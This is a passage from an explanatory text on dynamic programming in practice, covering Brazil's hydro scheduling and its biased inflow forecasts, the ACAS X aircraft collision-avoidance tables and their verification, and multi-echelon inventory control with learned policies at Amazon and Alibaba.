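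The present settings give the worst 15% of scenarios a total weight of 49%, with 40% assigned directly and 9% coming through the ordinary average. These settings are often misread. Canal Solar (2026), a trade publication, gives the weight as 40%. The 2025 change was partly a recalibration, as Miguel (2025) notes that the official commission had found the old settings too permissive in the hybrid model.

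A second safeguard, in use since 2020, is a set of minimum storage levels for the end of the dry season, such as 20% of capacity in the Southeast. The model can let storage fall below these levels, but at a penalty as high as the running cost of the most expensive thermal plant.

The choice of settings is partly political, since thermal generation that protects the reservoirs also raises prices. Before the decision for 2027, Canal Solar (2026) described a growing dispute over energy security and affordable tariffs. The technical committee simulated 2026 with inflows at 60% and 80% of average, starting from low and from healthier reservoirs. It compared the thermal generation with the amount required under the government's reference curve for storage. Setting $\lambda$ to 35% was enough to meet that requirement in full, but on June 10, 2026, the government's monitoring committee kept 40% because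 it was the value closest to the existing level of risk aversion.

MME's *CMSE define os parâmetros do nível de aversão ao risco* (2026), the energy ministry's account of the decision, cites a large fall in charges for running plants outside the model's schedule as evidence that the settings work. But heavy rain in 2022 and 2023 had refilled the reservoirs, which would have reduced the need to depart from the schedule under almost any settings.

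### Forecasts with too much rain

Brigatto and colleagues question the model's inflow forecasts. The official forecasts return towards the average of a record that begins in 1931, so they are too high when a drought persists. Between 2011 and 2026 they were too high by a statistically significant margin in the Southeast and the Northeast. SDDP requires convexity, which limits the possible remedies because nonlinear forecasting models cannot be fed directly into the calculation.

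In the two-season example, suppose the operator starts with 9 units and expects an inflow of 4 or 8 when the true possibilities are 2 and 6. Only the first 2 units kept seem to be worth 40 each, and the rest seem to be worth 10 each. The operator releases 7 units instead of 6, and the price falls from 40 to 20. The expected total cost appears to be 100 but is 180, compared with 160 for the best decision. Brigatto and colleagues prove for a simplified system that optimistic forecasts never raise the water value at a given storage level and never reduce the best immediate release.

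During the 2021 drought, Brazil ran thermal plants that the model hadn't scheduled, at a cost to consumers of more than \$3.8 billion. This doesn't prove that the forecasts were to blame, since dry weather and other simplifications in the model also affected operations. To isolate the forecasts, the researchers calculated one policy with the official inflow model and another with a corrected one, then tested both on the same 2,000 simulated inflow sequences over five years:

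| | Official forecasts | Corrected forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average total cost, billion reais | 208 | 29 |
| Sequences with power cuts | 10.3% | 0.9% |
| Average spot price, reais per MWh | 311 | 232 |

The policy based on the official forecasts kept prices lower for most of each year, but it used too much water, and prices then peaked sharply in the dry season. The sevenfold difference in cost probably overstates what better forecasts would save. The test sequences came from the corrected model, which favours the policy calculated with it. The tests also left out the emergency measures that operators take in a real drought, and the model puts a very high penalty on power cuts. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size, because it agrees with both the proof and the operating record.

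Risk aversion can partly compensate for the forecast error, since extra weight on dry scenarios raises the water value. But the error does most harm when storage is low, and a fixed weight can't adjust to that. Hydroelectric companies may have little reason to press for a correction. In a simplified calculation of their income in bad quarters, Brigatto and colleagues found that a typical producer earned more under the policy with the biased forecasts, because scarcity raised prices.

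At its June meeting, the monitoring committee also asked for a timetable of improvements to the models. The improvements included better convergence, a shorter planning horizon, weekly updates of the cost-to-go and a review of which past river flows the forecasts should use.

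## Avoiding mid-air collisions: a policy computed in advance

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells the pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft comes dangerously close. Its successor, ACAS X, takes similar advice from a table that engineers compute by dynamic programming before the flight. The engineers kept the number of states small enough to list. The cuts that approximate the value of stored water wouldn't work here because they require a convex cost-to-go. The danger is greatest when two aircraft are at the same height and falls as one moves above or below the other, so the cost-to-go has a hump in the middle.

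TCAS follows rules that people wrote by hand. Once a second, it divides the distance to the other aircraft, called the *intruder*, by the closing speed to estimate when the two will meet, and it projects their heights along straight lines. If both the time and the projected height difference are small, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent and advises whichever gives more separation. Many other rules deal with faulty measurements and pilots who don't respond as expected.

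These rules had become hard to change. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) report in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* that the latest version, 7.1, took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained few changes. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) write in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* that nobody could still explain why some of the rules existed. Working at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, they proposed that engineers model how aircraft move and let a computer find the best advice.

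A 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, exposed a gap in TCAS's rules. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew descended on an air traffic controller's instructions. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that reversing the other crew's advisory would have prevented the collision, but the rules didn't allow it. Engineers later added a rule for that situation.

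### Aircraft that move at random

The basic model, which Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, describe in full, has two aircraft approaching head-on at a constant closing speed. Only one of them has a collision avoidance system. The state has five parts:

- the intruder's height relative to the equipped aircraft
- the equipped aircraft's vertical speed
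- the intruder's vertical speed
- the number of seconds until the aircraft meet horizontally
- the advisory in force, and how long the pilot will take to act on it

The last part is there because pilots don't react at once. In the model, a pilot takes 5 seconds to act on a first advisory and 3 seconds on a later one. The chance of a collision depends on how much of that delay is left, so the state includes a countdown. The advisories and countdowns together have 23 possible values.

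The first advisory is to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The system can then strengthen the advisory to 2,500 feet per minute, weaken it again, reverse its direction or withdraw it.

Each second, the intruder's vertical acceleration is a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 3 ft/s², about a tenth of the acceleration of gravity (g). The equipped aircraft moves in the same way until its pilot acts on an advisory. The aircraft then accelerates at g/4, or g/3 for later advisories, until it reaches the advised vertical speed.

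A *near mid-air collision* means that the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The costs in the basic model are:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 |
| First advisory | 0.01 |
| Reversing an advisory | 0.01 |
| Strengthening an advisory | 0.009 |
| Each second without an advisory | −0.0001 |

An advisory is worth issuing if it lowers the chance of a near collision by more than one percentage point, ignoring the smaller terms in the model. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos chose the numbers behind this threshold "somewhat arbitrarily", and engineers later changed them many times.

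### Calculating on a grid

Heights and speeds vary continuously, so the backward calculation needs a grid. The basic model has 21 relative heights (100 feet apart), 21 vertical speeds for each of the two aircraft (250 feet per minute apart), and 41 times from 0 to 40 seconds. With the 23 advisory values, this makes 21 × 21 × 21 × 41 × 23 states, or about 8.7 million.

An aircraft rarely moves from one grid point to another. If the next relative height is 130 feet, the calculation treats it as 100 feet with probability 0.7 and 200 feet with probability 0.3, so the average is still 130 feet. When the height and both vertical speeds fall between grid values, this method, called *interpolation*, spreads the probability over the eight surrounding points. To keep the sums short, the calculation also replaces the random accelerations with five cases: neither aircraft accelerates (weight 1/3), or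 one of the two accelerates up or down (four cases, weight 1/6 each).

The grid also adds some randomness. A relative vertical speed of 250 feet per minute changes the height difference by about 4 feet in a second, and the grid represents this as a 4% chance of a 100-foot jump. A finer grid would add less randomness but have more states.

The calculation starts at the moment the aircraft meet. The cost at that point is 1 if their heights differ by less than 100 feet, and 0 otherwise. The calculation then works backward one second at a time, using the Bellman equation to average over the possible next grid points. Computing the whole table takes less than a minute on one processor.

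The table stores the cost of every permitted action rather than just the best one, because the system can interpolate between costs but not between "climb" and "descend". In flight, the system interpolates the cost of each action at the aircraft's actual position and takes the action with the lowest cost. Each state has about four permitted actions, and the table occupies 263 megabytes.

Some of the resulting advice is intuitive. The system issues no first advisory in the last 5 seconds because the pilot couldn't act on it in time. If the equipped aircraft is already climbing fast, the advice may be to keep climbing even though the intruder is above, because there is too little time to pass below it.

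Other advice surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. When the two aircraft are at nearly the same height, the system often waits longer to issue an advisory than it would if their heights differed more. Suppose the intruder will soon climb with probability 1/4, descend with probability 1/4, or stay level with probability 1/2. Advising a climb now costs 0.01, and there is a 1/4 chance that the intruder also climbs and the advisory has to be reversed, which costs another 0.01. The expected cost is therefore 0.0125. If the system waits, it needs an advisory only if the intruder stays level, so the expected cost is 0.005. If 1% of late advisories fail, the expected cost of waiting rises to 0.01, which is still lower than the cost of advising now. If 2% fail, it rises to 0.015, and the system should advise at once.

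### Separating horizontal from vertical motion

Real aircraft also turn and change speed, so nobody knows exactly when, or whether, they will meet. Describing their horizontal motion takes three more variables: the distance between the aircraft, their relative speed and its direction. A grid for these variables has about 730,000 points. Combining each point with every vertical state would take over a terabyte of storage.

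Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos avoid this by using the fact that the advisories are only vertical. In their model, climbing or descending has no effect on horizontal motion, so they can calculate the two parts separately. Let $D_k(y)$ be the probability that aircraft in horizontal state $y$ first come within 500 feet of each other horizontally after $k$ seconds. If they are already that close, $D_0(y) = 1$ and the other probabilities are zero. Otherwise $D_0(y) = 0$, and

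$$D_k(y) = \sum_{y'} p(y' \mid y)\, D_{k-1}(y').$$

This is a backward calculation with nothing to decide. The vertical table gives $J_k(x,a)$, the cost of action $a$ in vertical state $x$ if the aircraft will meet in exactly $k$ seconds. During the flight, the system combines the two:

$$J(x,y,a) = \sum_{k=0}^{39} D_k(y)\, J_k(x,a) + D_{\text{later}}(y)\, J_{\text{later}}(x,a),$$

where "later" covers aircraft that won't meet within 39 seconds. The two sets of tables together take about 500 megabytes.

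In one simulated encounter, there was a 40% chance that the aircraft would not come close within the period covered. The expected costs were 0.0093 for a descent, 0.0097 for no advisory and 0.0113 for a climb, so the system advised a descent. The intruder then descended faster, and the system reversed its advisory to a climb three seconds after issuing it. The aircraft passed 595 feet apart vertically. Under TCAS, which advised a climb much earlier and then reversed it to a descent, they passed 44 feet apart.

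The combination is only approximately optimal. Each $J_k$ is the cost for a decision maker who knows the meeting time and will use that knowledge in every later decision. The meeting time is actually uncertain, and remains so, which makes the weighted average somewhat too low.

### Weighting the table by what the sensors show

TCAS sensors measure distance well but direction poorly. In the model, their typical error is 50 feet in distance and 10 degrees in direction, and they receive the intruder's altitude in steps of 25 feet. The system uses Kalman filters to turn these measurements into a belief state, which it represents as a set of possible states, each with a probability.

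One way to use the table would be to look up the most likely state. But suppose there is a 60% chance that the intruder will miss and a 40% chance that it is on a dangerous course, with the following costs:

| | Intruder will miss (60%) | Dangerous course (40%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advisory | 0 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| Advisory | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.014 |

In the most likely state, no advisory is best. Weighting the costs by their probabilities makes an advisory better, and ACAS X does this. In symbols, it chooses the action $a$ that minimises

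$$\sum_s b(s)\, J(s,a),$$

where $b(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ and $J(s,a)$ is the cost in the table.

Researchers call this approximation QMDP. It accounts for uncertainty about the current state, but the costs in the table are calculated as if the system will know the exact state from the next second onwards. This can make waiting look better than it is, because the next measurement may not show whether the intruder is above or below. The approximation also assigns no value to getting better measurements through the choice of action.

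Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos expected the last omission to have little effect, because climbing or descending hardly changes the information the sensors provide. The method is still only approximate here, though it would be exact in the linear-quadratic problem.

### Simulated encounters

Near collisions are too rare for flight tests to measure how often they happen, so the main evidence comes from simulation. In the first test, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos simulated a million head-on encounters with perfect sensors. A later one used noisy sensors and a more realistic model of encounters, based on nine months of American radar data. The table compares the computed policy with TCAS:

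| Per million encounters | Head-on: computed policy | Head-on: TCAS | Radar-based: computed policy | Radar-based: TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near collisions | 3 | 169 | 70 | 143 |
| Encounters or alerts counted | 690,000 | 994,000 | 201,000 | 503,000 |
| Strengthened advisories | 93,000 | 40,000 | 107,000 | 12,000 |
| Reversed advisories | 9,600 | 197,000 | 800 | 3,300 |

The first comparison favours the computed policy because the simulated aircraft moved exactly as its model assumes. The second is more informative. There, the computed policy still had half as many near collisions with fewer than half as many alerts, but the advantage was much smaller than the factor of 56 in the first comparison. The computed policy also strengthened its advisories far more often, because it tends to start alerting later.

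The researchers also tested a policy on aircraft that flew more or less erratically than its model assumed. They computed the policy for random accelerations of 8 ft/s² and tested it with values from 0 to 15. Its performance worsened as the true value rose above 8, but it had fewer near collisions than TCAS at every value tested.

### Pilots who respond late

The basic model assumes that every pilot takes exactly 5 seconds to respond, but radar records show that real delays vary widely. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer therefore gave the pilot a 1/6 chance of responding in each second after a first advisory and a 1/4 chance after a later one. The delay after a first advisory still averages 5 seconds, but about one pilot in six takes 10 seconds or more.

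They devised two versions of this model. In the first, a pilot who doesn't respond to a changed advisory stops following any advisory. In the second, the pilot may continue with the old one. They computed a policy for each, and tested both, along with the original policy and TCAS, on 500,000 radar-based encounters. The table gives near collisions per million encounters, leaving out the policy for the second version, which performed much like the first:

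| How pilots respond in the test | Policy computed for a fixed delay | Policy computed for random delays | TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a fixed delay | 58 | 59 | 113 |
| At random, first version | 140 | 72 | 269 |
| At random, second version | 93 | 65 | 206 |

Allowing for pilots who respond late in the calculation hardly worsens performance when they respond on time, and it halves the risk in the first random test. It raises the share of encounters with an alert only from 11.5% to 12.9%, compared with 47.5% for TCAS.

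With a random delay, the system also has to estimate whether the pilot is following its advice. It does this from the aircraft's vertical speed, updating the probabilities every second. If the aircraft fails to descend after a descend advisory, the probability that the pilot is ignoring it rises, which changes the expected cost of each action. Neither version includes a pilot who does the opposite of what the system advises, as one crew did at Überlingen.

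### Adjusting the costs to get the right behaviour

The early policies were safer than TCAS but in some ways unacceptable to pilots. Holland and colleagues describe how, over fifteen months, engineers computed a policy, compared its behaviour with TCAS's, changed the costs and computed another, nine times in all. They tested each policy on encounter models and on recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters. They also examined hundreds of encounters individually and used a flight simulator to check the timing of alerts.

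The first policy reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The engineers raised the penalty for a reversal and ruled out a second reversal by making its penalty infinite. The first three policies also ordered too many climbs and descents, so the engineers raised the penalty for alerts in general and added one that grows with the difference between the aircraft's vertical speed and the advised speed. The revised policy replaced many climbs and descents with milder advice, such as levelling off.

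| Compared with TCAS | First policy | Ninth policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals | nearly 5 times as many | about two-thirds fewer |
| Advisories to cross the intruder's altitude | 54% more | 53% fewer |
| Disruptive climbs and descents | more | 28% fewer |

In the encounter model, 1.48% of the near collisions that would have happened without any system still happened with the ninth policy, compared with 3.60% with TCAS. Holland and colleagues report a reduction in alerts of 50% in one place and 59% in another.

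The comparison of alerts is less reliable than the comparison of collision risk. The recordings include only encounters in which TCAS issued an alert, so they omit any in which only the new system would have. The engineers also adjusted the costs using the same recordings on which they measured the improvement. However, the computed policy also issued far fewer alerts in the radar-based simulations, which don't have the first problem.

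The engineers therefore set the costs in the final version partly to produce behaviour they had already decided they wanted. As with the adjusted weights of a linear-quadratic regulator, being optimal for these costs is only weak evidence that the policy is good. Stronger evidence is that it does better than TCAS on measures that matter in themselves, such as near collisions and unnecessary alerts. Fixing one kind of behaviour can also make another worse. For example, an infinite cost prevents a second reversal even in a rare case where it would be the safest choice.

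Adjusting the costs can't correct a model that leaves something out. In 2012 ACAS X issued 38% more alerts than TCAS when aircraft were approaching parallel runways. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that the model didn't include such approaches, in which aircraft fly close together on purpose. The solution was a separate table that pilots can select for a particular nearby aircraft.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) scheduled a first flight test for August 2013, using existing TCAS sensors and twelve kinds of encounter. The test was meant to check that the software worked on real equipment and that pilots found the alerts suitable. In the radar-based simulations, the computed policy had only one near collision in about 14,000 encounters, a rate far too low for a flight test to confirm.

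### Looking for unsafe advice

Engineers can't read millions of table entries, but they can evaluate the policy with another backward calculation, which gives the probability of a near collision from each state. This takes eight seconds for all 8.7 million states, whereas simulating encounters from every state would take about 17 years, even at one minute per state. The probabilities still depend on the random model, and a small probability of collision doesn't prove that the policy is safe.

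Jeannin and colleagues looked for such a proof in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. They assumed that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, rather than moving randomly, and that the pilot follows the advisory within a set time. Under these assumptions, they worked out the positions and speeds for which the advisory is certain to prevent a near collision.

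Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height and one receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The pilot waits 5 seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of gravity. The aircraft reaches the advised speed after another 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 of the required 100 feet, and needs 2.4 more seconds to gain the other 61. If the aircraft stays level during the delay, the advisory is safe if it comes at least 10.6 seconds before the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally. The proof also allows the pilot to accelerate in the wrong direction during the delay, which lengthens the time required.

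The researchers used a program called KeYmaera to check the general formulas for these safe regions, then compared them with the advice in the table. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) reports this comparison for a version with 16 advisories and two tables, the larger of which has about 38 million points. The researchers found parts of the table that are provably safe, but also states in which following the advice could lead to a near collision. They reported these states to the ACAS X developers, with whom they were working.

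A state that fails this test may be safe in practice, because the method rejects any advisory that would be unsafe if it stayed in force, even if ACAS X would strengthen or reverse it in time. A state that passes may still be unsafe if the intruder turns or the sensors are wrong, since the proof assumes that neither happens. The method also leaves out corrections that the system makes in flight, for example near the ground. Finally, the comparison is made at grid points, but an aircraft is usually between them.

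The tables can also be too large for onboard computers, especially in versions for unmanned aircraft. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce the costs in the table, which reduced the storage needed by a factor of about 1,000. The training penalised errors more heavily if they could change which advisory had the lowest cost. The networks can still give different advice from the table in some states, so a proof about the table does not apply to them.

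### Approval and use

The FAA's standard for the airliner version, ACAS Xa, took effect in February 2020. In 2022 the agency stopped accepting applications to certify new TCAS designs under the old standard. But by September 2023 nobody had applied to certify an ACAS Xa unit, according to an FAA presentation (Maggard 2023, in *Collision Avoidance Systems*). American rules allowed airlines to use either system, while European rules still required TCAS. Europe approved ACAS Xa in 2025. Accounts since 2023 disagree on whether any airliners carry certified units.

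In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board later made recommendations on collision avoidance, and members of Congress introduced bills on the subject. Representative Samuel Graves introduced one of them, H.R. 7613, in February 2026. It would require certain aircraft to carry "collision prevention technology", a term defined in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *ANS to HR 7613* (2026). According to congress.wiki (2026), the bill last progressed on April 14 and would likely bring substantial equipment and certification costs for airlines, helicopter operators and owners of small aircraft.

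## Supplying many warehouses: exact structure and learned policies

In the storekeeper example, the supplier always had stock. A real shop usually orders from a depot that may have run out, so the shop's wait depends on what the depot ordered earlier. In *Optimal Policies for a Multi-Echelon Inventory Problem* (1960), Andrew Clark and Herbert Scarf showed that for a chain of stocking points, each supplying only the next, the backward calculation splits into separate problems with one variable each.

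### Echelon stock

The split depends on how the planner counts stock. Van Houtum (2006), in *Multiechelon Production/Inventory Systems*, defines the *echelon stock* of a stocking point as everything held there, plus everything held at or on its way to points further down the chain, minus what waiting customers are owed. If a depot holds 1 unit and the shop it supplies holds 2, the depot's echelon stock is 3. The shop's orders don't change this total because they move units from the depot to the shop. Only customer demand and outside deliveries change it.

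Suppose demand at the shop is 0, 1 or 2 per period with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Holding a unit for a period costs 1 at the depot and 2 in the shop, and a waiting customer costs 9. The shop receives goods from the depot immediately. Deliveries to the depot take one period and come from a supplier that never runs out, and orders have no fixed charge.

The first step is to divide the costs between the depot and the shop without changing the total. The depot pays 1 for each unit of its echelon stock, including units in the shop. The shop pays only the extra 1 for each unit left over. For each unit short it pays 10 instead of 9, because a waiting customer lowers the depot's echelon stock by 1 without saving any money.

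The second step is to solve the shop's problem as if the depot never ran out:

| Shop's stock after delivery | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's expected cost | 20 | 10 | 2.75 | 1 | 2 |
| Penalty if the shop can get no more than this | 19 | 9 | 1.75 | 0 | 0 |

The shop should order up to 2. If the depot's echelon stock after a delivery is only 1, the shop can't get beyond 1 and pays 1.75 more than it would like. Clark and Scarf passed this extra cost up the chain as a penalty on the depot. If $G$ is the shop's expected cost and $S$ its target, the penalty for an echelon stock of $x$ is

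$$P(x) = G(\min(x,S)) - G(S).$$

The third step is to solve the depot's problem with this penalty in place of the shop. Let $y$ be the depot's echelon stock plus what it has on order, $h$ its holding cost, $\mu$ the average demand per period, $L$ its delivery time and $D_L$ the demand during that time. The depot chooses $y$ to minimise

$$h\,\big(y - (L+1)\mu\big) + E\big[P(y - D_L)\big].$$

In the example this is 3.125 for $y = 2$, 1.44 for $y = 3$ and 2 for $y = 4$, so the depot's target is 3. Adding the shop's cost of 1 gives an average cost of 2.44 per period for the whole chain.

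This calculation ignores the restriction that neither the shop nor the depot can send stock back. Dropping a restriction can't raise the lowest possible cost, so 2.44 is a lower bound. A planner who restocks to the same targets every period never needs to send anything back, so this policy achieves the bound and is optimal.

A longer chain works the same way, with each point passing a penalty to the one above. Ten points with 100 stock levels each have 10²⁰ joint states, but the planner needs to solve only ten one-variable problems. The result requires that customers wait when stock runs out, that delivery times are fixed, and that no point below the top of the chain has a fixed order charge. If the top point has one, an (s, S) policy is optimal there.

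### One depot, two shops

Now suppose the depot serves two such shops. Each has 2 units, the depot is empty and no delivery is due tomorrow. Today the first shop sells nothing and the second sells 2. It would be best to have one of the two remaining units in each shop tomorrow, for a total expected cost of 5.5. But both are in the first shop, so the total expected cost is 1 + 10 = 11.

The depot's echelon stock is 2 in either case, so it no longer determines future costs. The state has to include the stock of every shop, and fifty shops with ten possible stock levels each have 10⁵⁰ combinations. The proof for the chain fails because the planner would now want to move a unit from one shop to the other.

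Researchers often assume that the planner can do this, which they call the *balance assumption*. It restores the step-by-step solution, and the resulting cost is a lower bound on the true cost. A practical policy keeps the same targets and brings the shops as close as possible to the ideal split without taking stock back. Its simulated cost is an upper bound, apart from sampling error. Van Houtum explains that the two bounds are close if imbalances are rare and small, and reports that IBM, Eastman Kodak and Philips have used methods based on this theory in large projects.

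### Three approximations

When the bounds are far apart, or customers don't wait, the planner needs *approximate dynamic programming*. One approach is to fit the cost-to-go. The planner chooses a formula $\tilde J(s;w)$ with adjustable weights $w$, picks sample states $s_1, \dots, s_m$, and repeats two steps:

$$y_i = \min_a \Big\{ c(s_i,a) + \gamma\, E\big[\tilde J(s';w)\big] \Big\}, \qquad w \leftarrow \arg\min_{w'} \sum_i \big(\tilde J(s_i;w') - y_i\big)^2.$$

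This method runs value iteration on a sample of states and uses the formula to estimate the values of the others. The fitting step can destroy the contraction property that makes exact value iteration converge, so the weights may never converge.

The choice of formula and sample also matters a great deal. Gijsbrechts, Boute and colleagues (2018) recount in *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Improve Inventory Management?* that Van Roy and colleagues in 1997 selected 23 features of a warehouse network by hand, including how unevenly stock was spread among the retailers. Gijsbrechts and colleagues used linear programming to fit a quadratic cost-to-go to states visited by a simple ordering rule. In 100 attempts on one problem, none of the resulting policies beat the simple rule, and some never ordered anything.

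A second approach, called *rollout*, starts from a simple rule $\pi$ and improves it by simulating ahead. For each action available now, the planner simulates what happens if $\pi$ makes all later decisions, and takes

$$a(s) = \arg\min_a \Big\{ c(s,a) + \gamma\, E\big[J^{\pi}(s')\big] \Big\},$$

where $J^{\pi}$ is the average simulated cost of following $\pi$. This is one round of policy iteration, carried out only for the states that actually arise.

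For example, suppose a depot has 3 units to last two days and serves two empty shops. Each shop has one customer a day with probability 1/2, and a customer who finds nothing leaves. The simple rule sends everything out immediately, each unit to the emptier shop. One shop gets 2 units and the other gets 1, and the shop with 1 unit loses a sale if it has customers on both days, which has probability 0.25. The alternative is to send one unit to each shop today and follow the rule tomorrow, so that the last unit goes to a shop that has sold out, if there is one. A sale is then lost only if both shops sell today and the one that gets nothing tomorrow has a customer that day, which has probability 0.125. Rollout therefore keeps one unit back on the first day.

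A third approach doesn't estimate a cost-to-go at all. The planner writes the policy as a formula with parameters $\theta$ and adjusts them to lower the average cost $C$ over $H$ demand histories $\xi^1, \dots, \xi^H$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \nabla_\theta\, C(\theta, \xi^h),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose a shop restocks to $\theta$ every morning, and pays 1 for each unit left over and 9 for each unit short. One more unit would cost 1 on days with stock left and save 9 on days with a shortage. If a target of 100 is too low on 20% of days, the slope is 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, and a step size of 5 raises the target to 105. The target settles where shortages occur on 10% of days.

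In a real problem, an order also affects stock on later days, and software uses the chain rule to trace these effects through the whole history. This works only if costs change smoothly with orders. A fixed charge per order makes costs jump, so the method doesn't suit the problem that (s, S) policies solve.

### Learning from transitions

The first two approaches need the probabilities of what happens next, or a simulator that reproduces them. *Reinforcement learning* needs only observed transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the resulting cost and the next state. *Q-learning*, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The collision-avoidance table stores costs of the same kind. After each transition the learner updates one entry:

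$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\, Q(s,a) + \alpha \Big[ c + \gamma \min_{a'} Q(s',a') \Big].$$

Suppose the old estimate is 20, the action costs 3, and the best action in the next state has an estimate of 18. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the new evidence is 3 + 16.2 = 19.2, and a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.1 moves the estimate to 19.92. The update doesn't need the probabilities in the Bellman equation, because many small updates average over the possible next states. Like the catalogue firm, the learner must sometimes try actions that look bad. Few firms would place random orders just to learn from them, so they usually train the learner in a simulator.

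*Deep* reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, a formula with thousands or billions of adjustable weights. Some versions use two networks, one to choose actions and the other to estimate their cost.

### Simulated tests

Gijsbrechts and colleagues tested A3C, a two-network algorithm, on six problems with a single shop, lost sales and delivery times of two to four periods. These problems are small enough to solve exactly with dynamic programming, so the excess over the lowest possible cost is known. *Neural Inventory Control in Networks via Hindsight Differentiable Policy Optimization* (Alvo, Russo and Kanoria, 2023) later used the same problems to test a neural policy trained by direct adjustment.

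| Policy | Excess cost across the six problems |
|---|---|
| Same order every period | 11% to 69% |
| Order up to a target | 3.8% to 9.9% |
| A3C, best of about 250 settings | 3.0% to 6.7% |
| Order up to a target, with a cap on each order | 0.2% to 1.5% |
| Direct adjustment, worst of 12 settings | less than 0.25% |

A3C performed worse than a rule with two parameters that a computer can tune in seconds or minutes. Each A3C setting took about 24 hours of processor time, and the initial tuning for this and a second inventory problem cost around \$2,500. A3C beat the simple rules when deliveries took much longer. With an average demand of 5, always ordering 5 piles up stock, while always ordering 4 loses a fifth of sales. A3C had learned to alternate between the two. Gijsbrechts and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that mixes orders of 4 and 5, and it did as well as A3C.

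The success of direct adjustment suggests that the problem was A3C, not neural policies in general. A3C treats the shop as a black box and has to learn by trial and error that an order raises stock, whereas direct adjustment uses the arithmetic of stock and orders, which any firm knows.

Alvo and colleagues also tested networks in which a depot supplies several shops. With a depot that can't hold stock and three to ten shops whose customers wait for out-of-stock goods, the policy's cost was at most 0.47% above a lower bound, taking the best of three training runs. No useful bound exists for a depot that holds stock and shops that lose sales when they run out, so the researchers could only compare policies with one another. An ordinary neural network did badly with many shops and few demand histories. With 50 shops and 16 histories, its cost was over 22% above that of the best policy found.

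They then used one small network for all the shops and another to summarise the state of the whole system. This design stayed within 5% of the best policy and needed far less data, because what it learns at one shop applies to the others. Alvo and colleagues also cite another researcher's tests with one warehouse and several locations, in which a standard deep learning algorithm often did worse than a simple rule based on echelon stock.

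### Replaying the past at Amazon

In *Deep Inventory Management* (2022), Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues trained Amazon's ordering policy by direct adjustment on the company's records. They took each product's past demand, prices and costs as given and calculated how much a different policy would have earned. In the simulation, stock rises when the policy's orders arrive and falls with each sale.

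The replay is valid only if demand would have been the same under the other policy. For example, customers may stop looking for a product after finding it out of stock twice. Records from a period with frequent shortages would then understate what a better-stocked warehouse could sell, and the replay would favour orders that are too small.

Even if orders don't influence demand, they influence the sales records, which miss any demand that arrives after a product sells out. Madeka and colleagues estimate the missing demand from visits to the product's web page. If 2% of visits normally lead to a sale and 300 visits came while the product was out of stock, they add 6 units. The replay still leaves out complications such as suppliers who deliver less than Amazon ordered.

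If the assumption holds, replay uses data very efficiently, because the same records can test any number of policies. Assuming that products are independent, Madeka and colleagues prove an error bound that grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of policies. By this bound, comparing a million policies instead of a thousand, with the same accuracy and 95% confidence, takes about 65% more products.

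They trained on 104 weeks of data for 80,000 products and tested on 19 later weeks. The table gives total reward as a percentage of what a policy with perfect foresight would earn:

| Policy | Reward |
|---|---|
| Standard target level from a demand forecast | 65.5 |
| Soft Actor-Critic, a deep learning algorithm | 70.5 |
| A3C | 71.2 |
| Target level adjusted for delivery times | 74.3 |
| Random search over policy parameters | 78.1 |
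| Direct adjustment | 79.3 |

The learned policy earned 21% more than the standard rule but only 7% more than the adjusted rule. The adjusted rule also beat two of the deep learning algorithms. When the replay began with the stock Amazon had actually held, random search did slightly better than direct adjustment.

Amazon then ran a randomised trial with 10,000 products over 26 weeks. Products on the learned policy had 12% less stock (±6%) than those on the existing system, with no statistically significant difference in revenue. This is good evidence that the policy reduced stock in operation. But the existing system used the standard rule, so the trial doesn't show that learning beats the best simple rule. The published table also gives no margin of error for revenue, and even a small loss of sales could cancel the savings from holding less stock.

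### Alibaba's deployment

Amazon researchers have since tried to build known results into their policies. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* does this for classic problems such as perishable goods and ordering from two suppliers. In *DeepStock*, Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe a similar method that Alibaba uses on its shopping site Tmall. The neural network produces a target stock level, and the policy orders the difference between that target and the total stock, including outstanding orders. The network calculates the target as a weighted sum of recent sales, demand forecasts and a constant, and learns the weights.

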